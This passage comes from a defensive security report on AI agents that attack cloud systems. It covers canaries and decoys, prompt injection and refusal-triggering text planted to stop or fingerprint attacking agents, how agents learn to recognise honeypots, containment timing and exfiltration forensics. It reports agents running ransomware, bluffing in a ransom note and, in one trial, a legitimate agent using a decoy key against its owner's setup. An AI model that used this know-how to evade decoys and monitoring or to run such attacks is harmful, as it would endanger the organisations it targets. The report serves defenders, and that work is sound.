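In November, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reported that a modified copy of ARTEX, the multi-agent attack system, touched a canary in all 59 runs.

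| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

The last column measures the combined effect of the canaries and the traps in the account designed to mislead the agents, but the times are still useful. In a real attack with ARTEX that Google investigated, an agent produced 240 log events, and someone had to work out which ones mattered. A canary alert identifies the stolen account and gives the responder a place to start.

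An agent that already has an easy way in may ignore decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key, and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In two sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions to find out what decoys add to ordinary repairs. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with it closed. In the remaining 20, a canary replaced the leaked key. The agent again failed every time, and the service identified and blocked it in 19 of those sessions. The canary therefore added detection, but no measurable prevention beyond what closing the leak achieved.

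The experiment used one small service and two models, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, that are far weaker than the best available. The prompt for the 60 sessions also told the agent which pages to try. But the advice on placement is sound. A canary works best where an intruder would expect a real credential, after the owner has removed the real one.

### Text that reveals its reader

Planted text can also help show whether a language model is reading it. Clark reports that JadePuffer's agent acted on such text in sessions weeks apart, which makes coincidence less likely.

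Clark does not include the planted text or the agent's response, or say how many sessions there were or how often the agent read such text without reacting. Other defenders can't copy the method or estimate how reliable it is without these details. Sysdig may have withheld them so that attackers could not filter the text out, but Clark gives no reason.

Suppose, for example, that a note on a decoy server says old passwords are on an internal page named after the month that follows March. No link leads to the page, and no program uses it. A scanner that collects links and passwords would not request a page called "april", but a language model could do so within seconds. A person could solve the puzzle too, so the timing matters. A request two seconds after the note was opened suggests a model, but a request a minute later could come from either.

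Early experiments used prompt injection, hiding instructions in text so that a model follows them as if they came from its user. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) traces the defensive use of this method to late 2024, when researchers placed such instructions in honeypots to make agents reveal themselves or sabotage their own attacks. Developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, so results from that period may not apply to current models.

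Pasquini and colleagues avoid the problem by offering a reward that agents can get only by writing useful text. One decoy service offers deployment keys but first requires a written explanation of each change. Models differ in the wording and detail of these explanations. The service also requests the model's name, and many agents give it truthfully. Using both clues, the researchers identified the right model among 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases. When they told agents to give a false name, the explanations still helped to identify the model.

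The model that JadePuffer's agent used is still unknown, but a trap like this might have provided evidence about it. The trap would be less reliable for a model the writing test doesn't cover, because the test always returns the closest match among the models it does cover.

### Text that stops or misleads an agent

Other planted text is meant to interrupt the attack. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes decoy credentials, misleading information and endless loops that exploit weaknesses of language models. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) note in *Rouxii* that these defences protected all 11 practice servers in the original tests, but the attacking agents had no instructions for recognising deception.

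Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) describes a different approach, in which a short text in a decoy secret mentions a subject that the attacking model, or the company running it, refuses to handle. Sensitive biological topics worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Chinese political topics worked on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Tracebit often added prompt injection to strengthen the effect.

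Across five models and 152 runs, the share of attacks that gained full administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. For Opus 4.8 it fell from 93% to zero. Some agents still managed smaller steps. With the text, 15% of runs completed at least one attack path, compared with 91% without it.

The comparison account had no decoys, so this test can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. A later Tracebit study helps because its comparison account contained ordinary canaries, and 70 of 71 runs still reached an objective. Ordinary canaries evidently do little to stop an agent by themselves. Tracebit had not tested models with their refusals removed. An attacker who runs a Chinese model on private hardware might also avoid the provider's filters.

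Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine kinds of trap against seven models in 773 runs. With all nine in place, the number of runs that reached an objective fell to 13 of 70. Tracebit excluded refusals and technical failures, so the drop came from agents wasting time or abandoning real targets.

The most effective single trap described was a fake security report that labelled vulnerable resources as canaries. With four of the models, it reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. But the report also gives a human attacker, or a model that doubts it, a list of the company's real weaknesses. A company that knows its weaknesses well enough to write such a report should fix them.

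Traps that delay an attacker are less risky. When GLM had to crack encrypted files in stages, its average time to its first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31, though all ten runs still succeeded. This trap is useful only if somebody responds during the extra 27 minutes.

Stronger models were harder to deceive. GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs despite all nine traps, although its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9. In the November tests with ARTEX, Astra reached no objectives in ten runs, so the software that controls the model probably matters too. Results are likely to change with each new model or attack tool.

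### A decoy Flowise server

In October 2026, the security company Sekoia published a second field case, *A honeypot's tale*. Its researchers set up a decoy server running Flowise, which, like Langflow, connects language models to company databases, credentials and tools. One attacker stole credentials from the server, then tried to use the server's AI agent to help with further attacks by giving it reconnaissance material to analyse.

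Like JadePuffer, the Flowise attacker wanted the credentials, but in this case the AI agent belonged to the defender. An attacker who asks a decoy agent for help reveals their goal and perhaps their next target. The defender can learn this without tricking the attacker's own model.

A working AI model offered as bait can also help an attacker harm others. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's decoy AI systems recorded attackers using exposed AI services to run agents against real organisations. Defenders who use such a model should limit its budget, give it no real tools and review what it returns.

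### When an agent recognises a decoy

An attacker can tell an agent what decoys look like. Cordeiro and colleagues tested this with three models and well-known open-source honeypots that imitate login servers and industrial equipment. Without help, the models identified 19% of the honeypots. With an explanation of known warning signs in the prompt, they identified 97%, while false alarms on a real login server stayed at 0.7%. The signs were visible in both conditions, but the models usually failed to interpret them without the explanation.

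The result applies mainly to standard honeypots with published flaws. A real AWS key with no permissions gives fewer clues before somebody uses it. Tracebit warns that AI can still spot decoys that don't match their surroundings, such as one that nobody has accessed for six months. Owners should follow local naming conventions and update decoys when the surrounding systems change.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) explains that a suspicious agent can drop a target and spend its remaining effort elsewhere. This may still help the defender, because the agent may leave real systems alone too. Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that agents warned about possible deception were much less likely to cause the worst outcomes in Tracebit's tests.

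### Harm to the defender and to others

A company's own AI tools can also trigger these traps. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the canary, used that instead and lost its access. The first response to a canary alert should therefore be a block that staff can easily reverse. Text that triggers refusals could likewise stop a coding assistant halfway through a repair. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company does not use, and placing it in secrets that legitimate agents have no reason to read.

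Decoy servers carry a greater risk, because intruders can use them to attack other people. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a flaw in versions of the Cowrie honeypot before 2.9.0 that let attackers send unlimited web requests from it to other sites. They also cite a scan of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had gone without an update for 31 months.

The JadePuffer case may be a more serious example. If Sysdig's Langflow server was a decoy, the agent used it to reach and destroy someone else's production database. Clark's first report does not describe what limits the server had on outgoing connections. A decoy server should let attackers in but block their connections to other systems, and its owner needs a quick way to shut it down. Most companies can avoid this risk by planting decoy credentials instead of running decoy servers.

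Some researchers have gone further and attacked the agent's computer. David (2026) reports in *ARTEX Honeypots* that the security firm NebuSec built decoys that ran NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's container. Six of the decoys succeeded in 33 of 36 laboratory runs. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such methods may count as hacking back, which makes them unsuitable for general use.

Many countries prohibit unauthorised access to a computer, so a company that breaks into the machine attacking it may be breaking the law, even though it was attacked first. The machine may also belong to another victim whose server the attacker hijacked. A company can plant a canary or a misleading note without running code on anyone else's system, so it has little reason to take the legal risk of hacking back.

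## Containing an attack that moves in minutes

After an alert, defenders still have to contain the intruder by taking away the means to do more harm, for example by freezing a container or suspending a password. They therefore need to know how long they are likely to have before the next damaging step, and which actions fit into that time.

### A time budget for the second campaign

The budget is a simple sum:

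time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the next damaging step

The second JadePuffer campaign has the most detailed public timings to test it on. Clark gives a time for each script the agent wrote to run ENCFORGE on the host.

| Time | What the script added | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12:07:01 | Commands to the Docker socket | |
| 12:07:25 | A way to copy files out of the container | 24 s |
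| 12:08:08 | A shared helper for running commands | 43 s |
| 12:08:39 | A new throwaway container for each command | 31 s |
| 12:09:01 | Direct use of the socket, without a command-line tool | 22 s |
| 12:10:04 | Copying ENCFORGE to the host and a trial scan | 1 min 3 s |
| 12:12:28 | The live encryption run and a count of encrypted files | 2 min 24 s |

Clark gives the total as 5 minutes 24 seconds, but the times add up to 5 minutes 27 seconds. Encryption would have started slightly later, at 12:12:38 at the earliest. The last script starts one container to copy the ransomware, another for the trial scan and a third for the live run, and it waits five seconds after starting each.

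The encryption may never have begun. Clark does not report any encrypted files or explain how ENCFORGE came to be in the container, ready to copy, after the download had failed. Still, 12:12:38 is a sensible deadline for planning, because the attack would have been faster if the download had worked.

The time a defender has to respond depends on which event raises the first alert. These figures assume that each script ran as soon as it arrived.

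| First alert | Time | Left until 12:12:38 |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow uses the Docker socket | 12:07:01 | 5 min 37 s |
| A new privileged container starts | 12:08:39 at the latest | 3 min 59 s |
| A container copies a program to the host | 12:10:04 | 2 min 34 s |

The agent's actions before the first script could have triggered an even earlier alert. It had identified its user account, searched for credentials and checked that Docker responded, but Clark doesn't say when.

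### Sysdig's 5/5/5 target

In October 2023, Sysdig (2023) proposed that cloud security teams aim to detect an attack in five seconds, understand it in five minutes and respond in five more minutes. Sysdig has since rewritten its case for this target around AI-run attacks, but its current page, *555 benchmark*, gives the same three times.

The time limits in Sysdig's target add up to 10 minutes 5 seconds. Sysdig justifies the target by pointing to cloud attacks that take ten minutes or less, so a team that used all the time allowed would finish at least five seconds after such an attack ended.

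In the second campaign, the team would have been later than that. With an alert on the Docker socket at 12:07:01, it would have understood the attack by 12:12:06 and finished responding at 12:17:06, almost four and a half minutes after the deadline. A team with a prepared response that took less than half a minute would have just met the deadline. If the first alert had come from the privileged container at 12:08:39, the investigation alone would have lasted until 12:13:44, past the deadline.

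The first campaign gave defenders more time. The points-based rule from the earlier example would have raised an alert at 19:34:36, and given the eight minutes of probing, the encryption came at about 19:43 or later. A team on Sysdig's schedule would have had about three and a half minutes to act once it understood what was happening.

The five minutes of investigation are the best place to save time. If an action is easy to undo, the team can take it first and investigate afterwards.

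### How fast other attacks have moved

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS account on 28 November 2025. The attacker found an access key in a public storage bucket. The key belonged to a user account for AI tasks that could change the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. One of these functions ran with administrator rights. The attacker replaced its code three times, until the function created a new key for an administrator and returned it as output.

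All this happened within eight minutes of the theft of the first key. Brucato and Clark infer that the attacker used a language model, based on the speed and style of the code and on details a model probably made up, such as a nonexistent code repository. They call the attack AI-assisted, so it is weaker evidence than JadePuffer of what an agent does alone.

A team on the 5/5/5 schedule would still have been responding when the attacker became an administrator. But it might have prevented some of the later steps, in which the attacker copied secrets and internal data, ran AI models at the victim's expense and rented a machine that cost $32.77 an hour. Brucato and Clark don't give times for most of these steps, so nobody can say how much a response at ten minutes would have prevented. The team could also have noticed the attack earlier, when the attacker tried and failed to take on several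 administrator roles before changing the function.

CrowdStrike measures breakout time, or how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Adam Meyers, its head of intelligence, puts this year's average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026). Meyers also says a group CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA used an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds.

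The two breakout figures come from CrowdStrike's annual threat report and are not specific to AI agents. CrowdStrike sells detection and response products and was a sponsor of the coverage in which Meyers gave the figures. The command count measures how much the agent did, not how soon it did any damage.

The range still matters for planning. A team on the 5/5/5 schedule would have almost 19 minutes to spare against an average intruder. Only an automatic response would help against the fastest, because nobody could read, understand and act on an alert in 27 seconds.

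Many companies seem far from either standard. In CrowdStrike's *State of Cloud Detection and Response Survey*, 91% of 1,000 security leaders said they could not contain cloud intrusions in real time. But respondents may have interpreted "real time" very differently, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the result because it sells products to address the problem.

### Why hardening is not enough

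Patching and narrow permissions reduce the number of intrusions that need containing, but a test published in December 2026 suggests that even a careful company should expect some capable agents to get in.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike an earlier test network, it had no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

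| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the attacker extra access at the start.

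The test is good evidence that hardening alone may not keep such a model out, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against defenders who respond. The fastest run lasted 5 hours 18 minutes, long enough for people to act on an early alert if the network raised one. But six attempts at the median cost would total only about $1,000, so a defender who ejects an agent once should expect another try.

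Most current attacks need no such skill. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but has not seen them exploit new kinds of weakness.

### What each action stops and what it leaves

The table lists five containment actions, roughly from the quickest and narrowest to the slowest and most disruptive.

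| Action | What it stops | What it leaves | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The program that raised the alert | The way in, other programs, scheduled tasks | The program's memory |
| Pause the container | Every program inside it | Programs on the host or in other containers, copied passwords | None until somebody restarts it |
| Cut the container's network | Outside commands, access to other servers, outgoing data | Programs already running, scheduled tasks | Details of open connections |
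| Suspend credentials | New logins with them | Open sessions, tokens already issued, any other stolen credentials | Little, unless somebody deletes the account |
| Isolate the host | Traffic to and from everything on the machine | Programs running on it, stolen credentials used elsewhere | Little while it stays on. Turning it off loses the memory |

Stopping a process takes about a second but may achieve little. JadePuffer's agent sent each payload in a new web request, so it could have replaced a stopped program with its next request. Stopping Langflow itself would interrupt the attack, but many container systems would automatically restart it with the same flaw.

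Pausing a container is almost as quick, and it is easier to undo. Docker can freeze every program in a container and later resume them with their memory intact. A defender who confirms an attack should copy the memory and then replace the container, because unpausing it would also resume the attacker's code. Kubernetes has no equivalent command. If somebody freezes a container by other means, Kubernetes may restart it for failing its health checks, and the memory would be lost.

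Pausing the Langflow container at 12:07:10 would have stopped the second campaign's scripts, since they all ran inside it. After 12:12:38 it would have been too late, because the last script launches ENCFORGE in the background on the host and deletes the helper containers it used.

Cutting the network would not have stopped ENCFORGE either. Clark found no network functions in it, so it can encrypt files on a machine with no connections. The defender has to find its process on the host and freeze it. Linux has a signal that pauses a process so that it can be resumed later, whereas ending the process discards its memory. That memory may hold the key that encrypts the files, in a form the defender can use without the attacker's help. Clark's text describes one key per run, but a table in the same report suggests one per file, in which case the memory might hold only the latest key.

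If nobody can find the encrypting process within a few seconds, it is better to turn off the host, even though this loses the contents of its memory. The owner should then examine the disk from another machine instead of restarting the host normally. ENCFORGE can resume after an interruption without damaging the files it has already encrypted, so if anything launched it again, it would continue from where it stopped.

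Removing a rule from a security group, AWS's basic firewall, stops new connections but can leave existing ones open for a while. A defender who uses a security group to isolate a machine should check that the attacker's session has ended.

Credentials are the hardest part to contain, because a stolen password works from anywhere. In the first campaign, freezing the Langflow server would have left the attacker's root login to MySQL working. The database's owner could have locked that account, but would also have had to end any open sessions, because locking a MySQL account blocks only new logins.

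Defenders faced the same problem on a larger scale in the November 2025 attack. The attacker used 19 identities: five user accounts and 14 sessions under six AWS roles. Four of the accounts already belonged to the victim, and the attacker had added new keys to them. The fifth was new and had full administrator rights. Suspending the first stolen key would have left all the other credentials working.

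Role sessions need a further step because their temporary credentials stay valid until they expire. The owner can attach a rule to the role that denies requests from every session issued before a given time. Even this would not have blocked access through the machine that one of the attacker's scripts starts, which runs a notebook server open to the internet. Anyone who could reach that server could have run commands on it without AWS credentials.

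Before suspending anything, the defender should search the logs for keys, users and machines that each stolen identity created, and suspend them together. If the search takes more than a minute or two, the defender should suspend the known ones at once, even though the attacker may notice. Suspension only delays the attacker, so the owner still has to replace every exposed credential during recovery.

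### Automatic action or human approval

The main argument for automatic action is speed. A person who is asleep, in a meeting or working on another alert can easily take longer to respond than the attack allows. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and two partner organisations, argue that agents will shrink the time available for detection and response. They also expect attackers to run many operations at once, which would strain the people who sort alerts. They have no security product to sell, but their argument is largely a forecast. They recommend developing AI that analyses and ranks alerts, which would save decision time even if a person still approved every action.

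Sysdig, which sells automatic response, goes further. In August it used JadePuffer to promote a new product, and its founder, Loris Degioanni, said that by the time an alert arrives "your data's already gone" (Sysdig, 2026). That was not true of JadePuffer, where several detectable steps came minutes before the encryption. Even Sysdig says the product keeps a person involved in critical decisions.

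Customers seem to be adopting this practice. In its 2026 usage report, Sysdig found that 140% more organisations automatically end suspicious processes than a year earlier. The announcement doesn't include the share of customers who do this, so the rise could be from 5% to 12% or from 30% to 72%. It also doesn't include how many attacks the practice stopped or how many healthy programs it ended.

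David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues against agentic defence in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argues that an attacker whose exploit fails can try again, whereas a defender's mistake affects a live system. A firewall rule that breaks a business function can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Defence also lacks a clear signal of success, so Chismon wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

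Chismon mainly objects to letting AI choose the defensive action. A fixed rule that always pauses one container after one kind of event is much more predictable, and its owner can test it in advance. It can still pause the wrong container, so the objection about outages applies to it too. Chismon does not rule out automation, and suggests judging it by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

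Attackers can also use a company's automatic responses against it. If the company locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone can lock out its administrators by entering wrong passwords. If it blocks every address that sends a suspicious request, an attacker can get its customers blocked by sending one through a network those customers share. A response triggered by use of the Docker socket from inside Langflow is harder to abuse this way, since anyone who can trigger it already controls the container and could crash it anyway.

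### What a false alarm costs

Whether to act automatically depends partly on how often the alert is right. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that immediate action avoids and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, automatic action pays when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a company that trains its own AI model is choosing between two automatic responses. The first pauses a Langflow test server. A false alarm would stop work on the server for 15 minutes, costing $100 in lost time and $50 for the person who checks the alarm. The second isolates a production database, which would halt all orders for half an hour and cost $30,000.

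Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000. If we take the low end and assume a 50% chance that a real attacker would destroy the model while the team waited for approval, immediate action saves $37,500 on average. The table uses that figure for both responses to keep the comparison simple.

| | Pause the test server | Isolate the database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $150 | $30,000 |
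| Average result per alert if one in ten is real | Gain of $3,615 | Loss of $23,250 |
| Share of alerts that must be real to break even | 0.4% | 44% |

Pausing the test server is worthwhile even if only one alert in 250 is real. Isolating the database pays only if nearly half are.

The answer changes if the database holds records the company can't replace. With $1 million at stake and the same 50% chance, the break-even share falls to under 6%, so automatic isolation would save money on average even if only one alert in ten were real. A company with good backups would have less to lose and more reason to wait for a person.

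The formula assumes false alarms are accidental. If an attacker can trigger the response at will, they can choose how many false alarms occur, so the average is of little use.

### Which actions to automate

A company should automate an action if it affects only one container or credential, staff can reverse it within minutes, and only somebody already inside the system could trigger it. Any wider action needs a person's approval, unless the calculation above shows that the likely loss is large enough to justify acting at once. The rule gives these results for the attacks above.

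| Alert | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow uses the Docker socket, which it never needs | Pause its container | Automatic |
| A function creates a key for an administrator | Deactivate the new key | Automatic |
| A program encrypts many files in a model folder | Freeze that program | Automatic, with exceptions for backup software |
| A program's key works from an unfamiliar network | Suspend the key | Automatic if the program can stop safely, otherwise a person |
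| Many failed logins to an administrator's account | Slow down further attempts | Automatic, but only a person locks the account |
| One host shows signs of a container escape | Isolate the host | A person, with a time limit |
| An unfamiliar address deletes database tables | End the session, lock the account | A person, with a time limit, if customers depend on the account |

With a time-limited veto, the system alerts the person on duty and acts if nobody objects within, say, two minutes. Assuming detection takes five seconds, a veto period triggered by the first Docker alert in the second campaign would have ended at 12:09:06, three and a half minutes before the earliest encryption. If the copy to the host at 12:10:04 had triggered it instead, it would have ended 29 seconds before encryption began. A two-minute wait is too long to stop a 27-second breakout, and where an outage could injure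 someone, the system should never act without a person's approval.

Automatic rules also need a cap, such as one paused container per service per hour. Otherwise, a faulty software update that triggers the same alert everywhere could shut down the whole company. Once the system reaches the cap, it should call a second person and leave everything else running. The call should be urgent because an attacker might set off false alarms to use up the cap.

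The owner should time the containment process before relying on it. A tester can start a harmless privileged container on a test host and record when the alert arrives, when someone decides what to do and when the action takes effect. Suppose detection takes 20 seconds, the person on duty answers after six minutes and the pause takes 40 seconds. The total of seven minutes is 83 seconds longer than defenders had after the second campaign's first Docker command. Faster detection could save at most 20 seconds, while an automatic pause would cut the total to one minute.

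## Finding out whether data was stolen, and stopping it

Containment can stop a theft in progress, but the owner still has to find out what data the attacker has already taken. In the first campaign, a comment in the agent's code described the deleted databases as "already backed up" to a server at 64.20.53.230. Clark found no evidence of such a backup, and the address appears only in that comment in the captured payloads.

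Clark's statements about the server are not quite consistent. The indicator list in the first report labels it "Exfil / staging server", and Clark told CyberScoop that a human had provided a "staging server used for the stolen data". But on 20 July Clark wrote that there was no evidence of exfiltration in either campaign. That written finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. The operator may well have set up a server for stolen data, but nobody has shown that any arrived there.

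### What the attacker probably took

The agent or its operator may not have copied the databases. The ransom note doesn't threaten to publish anything, which would have been an obvious way to pressure the victim. It also says that the attacker encrypted customer data, but the captured code encrypts only the Nacos settings, so the agent's statements are unreliable. Such bluffing is common. According to AWS's *The anatomy of ransomware event targeting data residing in Amazon S3*, attackers who hold stored files to ransom often delete them without making copies.

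However, Sysdig saw only what passed through the Langflow server. The operator could have logged in to the exposed database from another machine days earlier and copied it. Sysdig found no evidence of copying, which makes a copy through Langflow less likely but is very weak evidence against a direct one. The victim's own logs, if they exist, might show whether the data was copied.

The agent did read the credentials. The code that fetched the credentials file from MinIO printed up to 3,000 characters of it, and Clark says the attacker's terminal displayed the key pair in full. The agent was working from outside, so whatever it read, including Langflow's user records, had already left the server. An owner in this position should replace credentials without waiting for proof of theft.

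In the second campaign, ENCFORGE had no network functions and so could not have stolen data itself, but the agent that staged it could have sent files out from the Langflow server before starting the encryption.

### Four routes out

| Route | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Upload from the server | A script sends a copy of a database to an outside address | Egress control |
| Copy between cloud accounts | A stolen key copies stored files into the attacker's own account | Policies on storage and on the company's cloud identities |
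| Direct database connection | The attacker logs in from another machine and reads tables | Limits on source addresses |
| Reply to the attacker's request | Code sent to Langflow returns the contents of a file | Closing the flaw, limiting replies, narrow read permissions |

Egress control means limiting which outside addresses a server may contact. Cloud servers often start with no such limits. AWS's *Security group rules* explains that a new security group has a rule allowing all outgoing traffic. The owner can replace it with rules that allow only the destinations Langflow needs, such as its database and the model providers it calls. Providers change their addresses, so it is usually easier to send web traffic through a proxy that allows destinations by name.

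In the first campaign, these limits would have blocked the scheduled task's calls to the attacker and any upload to 64.20.53.230. They would also have stopped the agent from reaching the victim's database through the Langflow server, although the attacker could still have connected to the database from elsewhere.

Egress rules can leave a gap for data theft through the domain name system (DNS), which servers use to look up names such as "example.com". AWS notes that security groups do not filter traffic to Amazon's DNS service. An intruder can put a password inside the name to be looked up, and the lookup then travels to a name server that the intruder runs. A name can hold only about 250 characters, so this method is slow for stealing a database but works well for stealing a key. A DNS firewall that permits lookups only for approved domains closes the gap.

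### Copies that never cross the company's network

An attacker with a stolen AWS key can use Amazon's storage service to copy files straight into a bucket in another account. The files never pass through the company's servers, so the egress rules on those servers don't stop the copying.

The owner needs two restrictions. The first is a bucket policy that accepts reads only from the company's own networks, so an attacker can't use a stolen key to read the bucket from their own computer. An intruder on a company server can get past that policy, so the second restriction forbids the company's identities from writing to storage outside the company. Both can block legitimate work, such as sending files to a supplier, so the owner has to list the exceptions before turning them on.

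Database snapshots need the same treatment. An attacker with enough rights can give another account the whole database by sharing a snapshot, without running a query.

### Why egress rules miss replies

Firewalls normally let servers reply to incoming requests, because a web server couldn't work otherwise. AWS's security groups, for example, let responses to permitted incoming traffic leave regardless of the outgoing rules. An attacker who queries an exposed database receives its rows as replies, and can take all its data this way even if the server isn't allowed to open outgoing connections.

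JadePuffer's agent used the reply route in the second campaign. Langflow's code-checking function reports errors in the code that users submit, so the agent's scripts deliberately raised an error and put their result in the error message, which Langflow returned. In Clark's example, the message contained only the size of a file the agent had just written, but it could as easily have contained a password or part of a customer table.

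Operators can protect the database by limiting which addresses can connect to it, and Langflow by fixing the flaw. If a Langflow server has to stay public, a proxy in front of it can replace detailed error messages with a generic one and limit how much data each visitor receives. The limit should apply to the total across all of Langflow's functions, because an intruder who can run code can switch to another function to send data out.

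Limiting the size of each reply works well against bulk theft. With a 10 KB limit, copying 10 GB takes a million requests, which somebody should notice. The limit does little to protect credentials, because they are small. If each of the first campaign's 600 or so payloads had brought back 3,000 characters, the total would have been about 1.8 MB. That is enough for thousands of passwords, so the only real protection for credentials is to keep them off the server.

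### Investigating after an attack

The investigator should work in this order:

1. Save all logs before they expire. Google keeps flow records for 30 days by default, and AWS's event history goes back 90 days.
2. Set the period to examine. It should start with the earliest sign of access, which may be weeks before the encryption.
3. List everything the attacker could have read, including data on other systems that the stolen credentials open.
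4. Compare outgoing traffic with the size of that data.
5. Check which files and tables the attacker's addresses and accounts actually read.
6. Record for each set of data whether the logs show theft, exclude it or leave it open.

No single log covers all of this, and most of the useful ones are off until somebody turns them on.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show | On by default? |
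|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow records | When data left, how much, and to which address | The content, or copies made inside the cloud provider's storage | No on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure |
| Storage access logs | Which files an account read or copied | What the attacker did with them afterwards | No on AWS and Azure. On Google Cloud, only for the BigQuery data service |
| Database audit logs | Which queries ran, and under which account | Often, how much data came back | Not in standard MySQL |
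| Billing figures | The daily volume sent to the internet | The files, the recipient, or a small theft | Yes on AWS |

The storage logs matter most because they can show which files were stolen. AWS calls reads of stored files "data events", and AWS's *Logging data events with CloudTrail* says that customers have to turn on the logging and pay extra for it. Panther's *Detecting and hunting for cloud ransomware part 1* adds that copying files between buckets is also a data event, so without this log an owner may have no record of the copy. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* says Azure keeps no such logs until the customer chooses where to send them.

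According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the audit logs also do not track access to public files, even when the owner has turned the logs on. If somebody makes a file public by mistake, the owner can't use these logs to identify who read it.

Flow logs have gaps too. AWS's *Flow log limitations* says that they leave out traffic to Amazon's DNS service, which security groups also do not filter. A security group would therefore not block a stolen password sent out in a DNS lookup, and the flow log would not record it. AWS may also skip some records when its systems run short of capacity.

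Google samples the traffic and estimates the rest. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs understanding byte and packet counts* puts the accuracy above 99% for totals based on millions of packets. A 20 MB table fits in about 14,000 packets, so the estimate for a theft of that size could be quite inaccurate. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* says that outgoing packets are sampled before the firewall checks them. An upload that the firewall blocked can therefore appear in the flow log, and the investigator has to compare the log with the firewall's rules before concluding that any data left the network.

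### Comparing a database's size with outgoing traffic

Investigators from Stroz Friedberg used this method on a storage bucket that its owner had mistakenly left public. According to LevelBlue's *Amazon Web Services*, the account normally sent just under 1 GB a day to the internet, but sent 26.17 GB on 16 May 2022. The bucket held just over 26 GB. Nobody had turned on logging of access to individual files, so the investigators inferred from the billing figures that everything in the bucket had probably been taken.

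The inference is reasonable but uncertain. If the total included the usual gigabyte, the unusual traffic was about 25.2 GB, slightly less than the whole bucket. Several strangers downloading the same few large files could also have produced a similar figure.

A database takes more work because its size on disk differs from the size of a stolen copy. Suppose a company's customer database takes up 40 GB, of which 10 GB is indexes that a thief would leave behind. The company exports the remaining 30 GB from a backup and compresses it to 7.5 GB, which is roughly the least traffic needed to steal a complete copy.

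The attacker had access for six hours. The flow records for the database server show the following, with imaginary figures.

| Destination | Sent during the attack | Usual amount in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own applications | 3.1 GB | 3.0 GB |
| The compromised Langflow server | 24 MB | 0 |
| Unfamiliar internet addresses | 6 MB | 0 |

At most about 130 MB of traffic is unexplained, less than 2% of a complete copy, so the attacker did not take the whole database over the network in those six hours. But a table of customers' names and email addresses might compress to 20 MB, which would fit in the traffic to the Langflow server, so the flow records can't rule out that it was stolen.

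The database audit log might show whether the attacker copied a table of customer records. If the log is complete and the attacker could not alter it, a lack of queries reading the table is good evidence that the attacker didn't copy it. If the log shows a query for the first 100 rows, the company knows which 100 customers to contact.

The result also assumes that the attacker was in the system for only six hours. An attacker who had been there for a month could have taken 7.5 GB at 250 MB a day, about 2% of this server's normal traffic. A billing total would hardly show that. Flow records would, because they list each destination separately, but only if the owner had kept them for the whole month.

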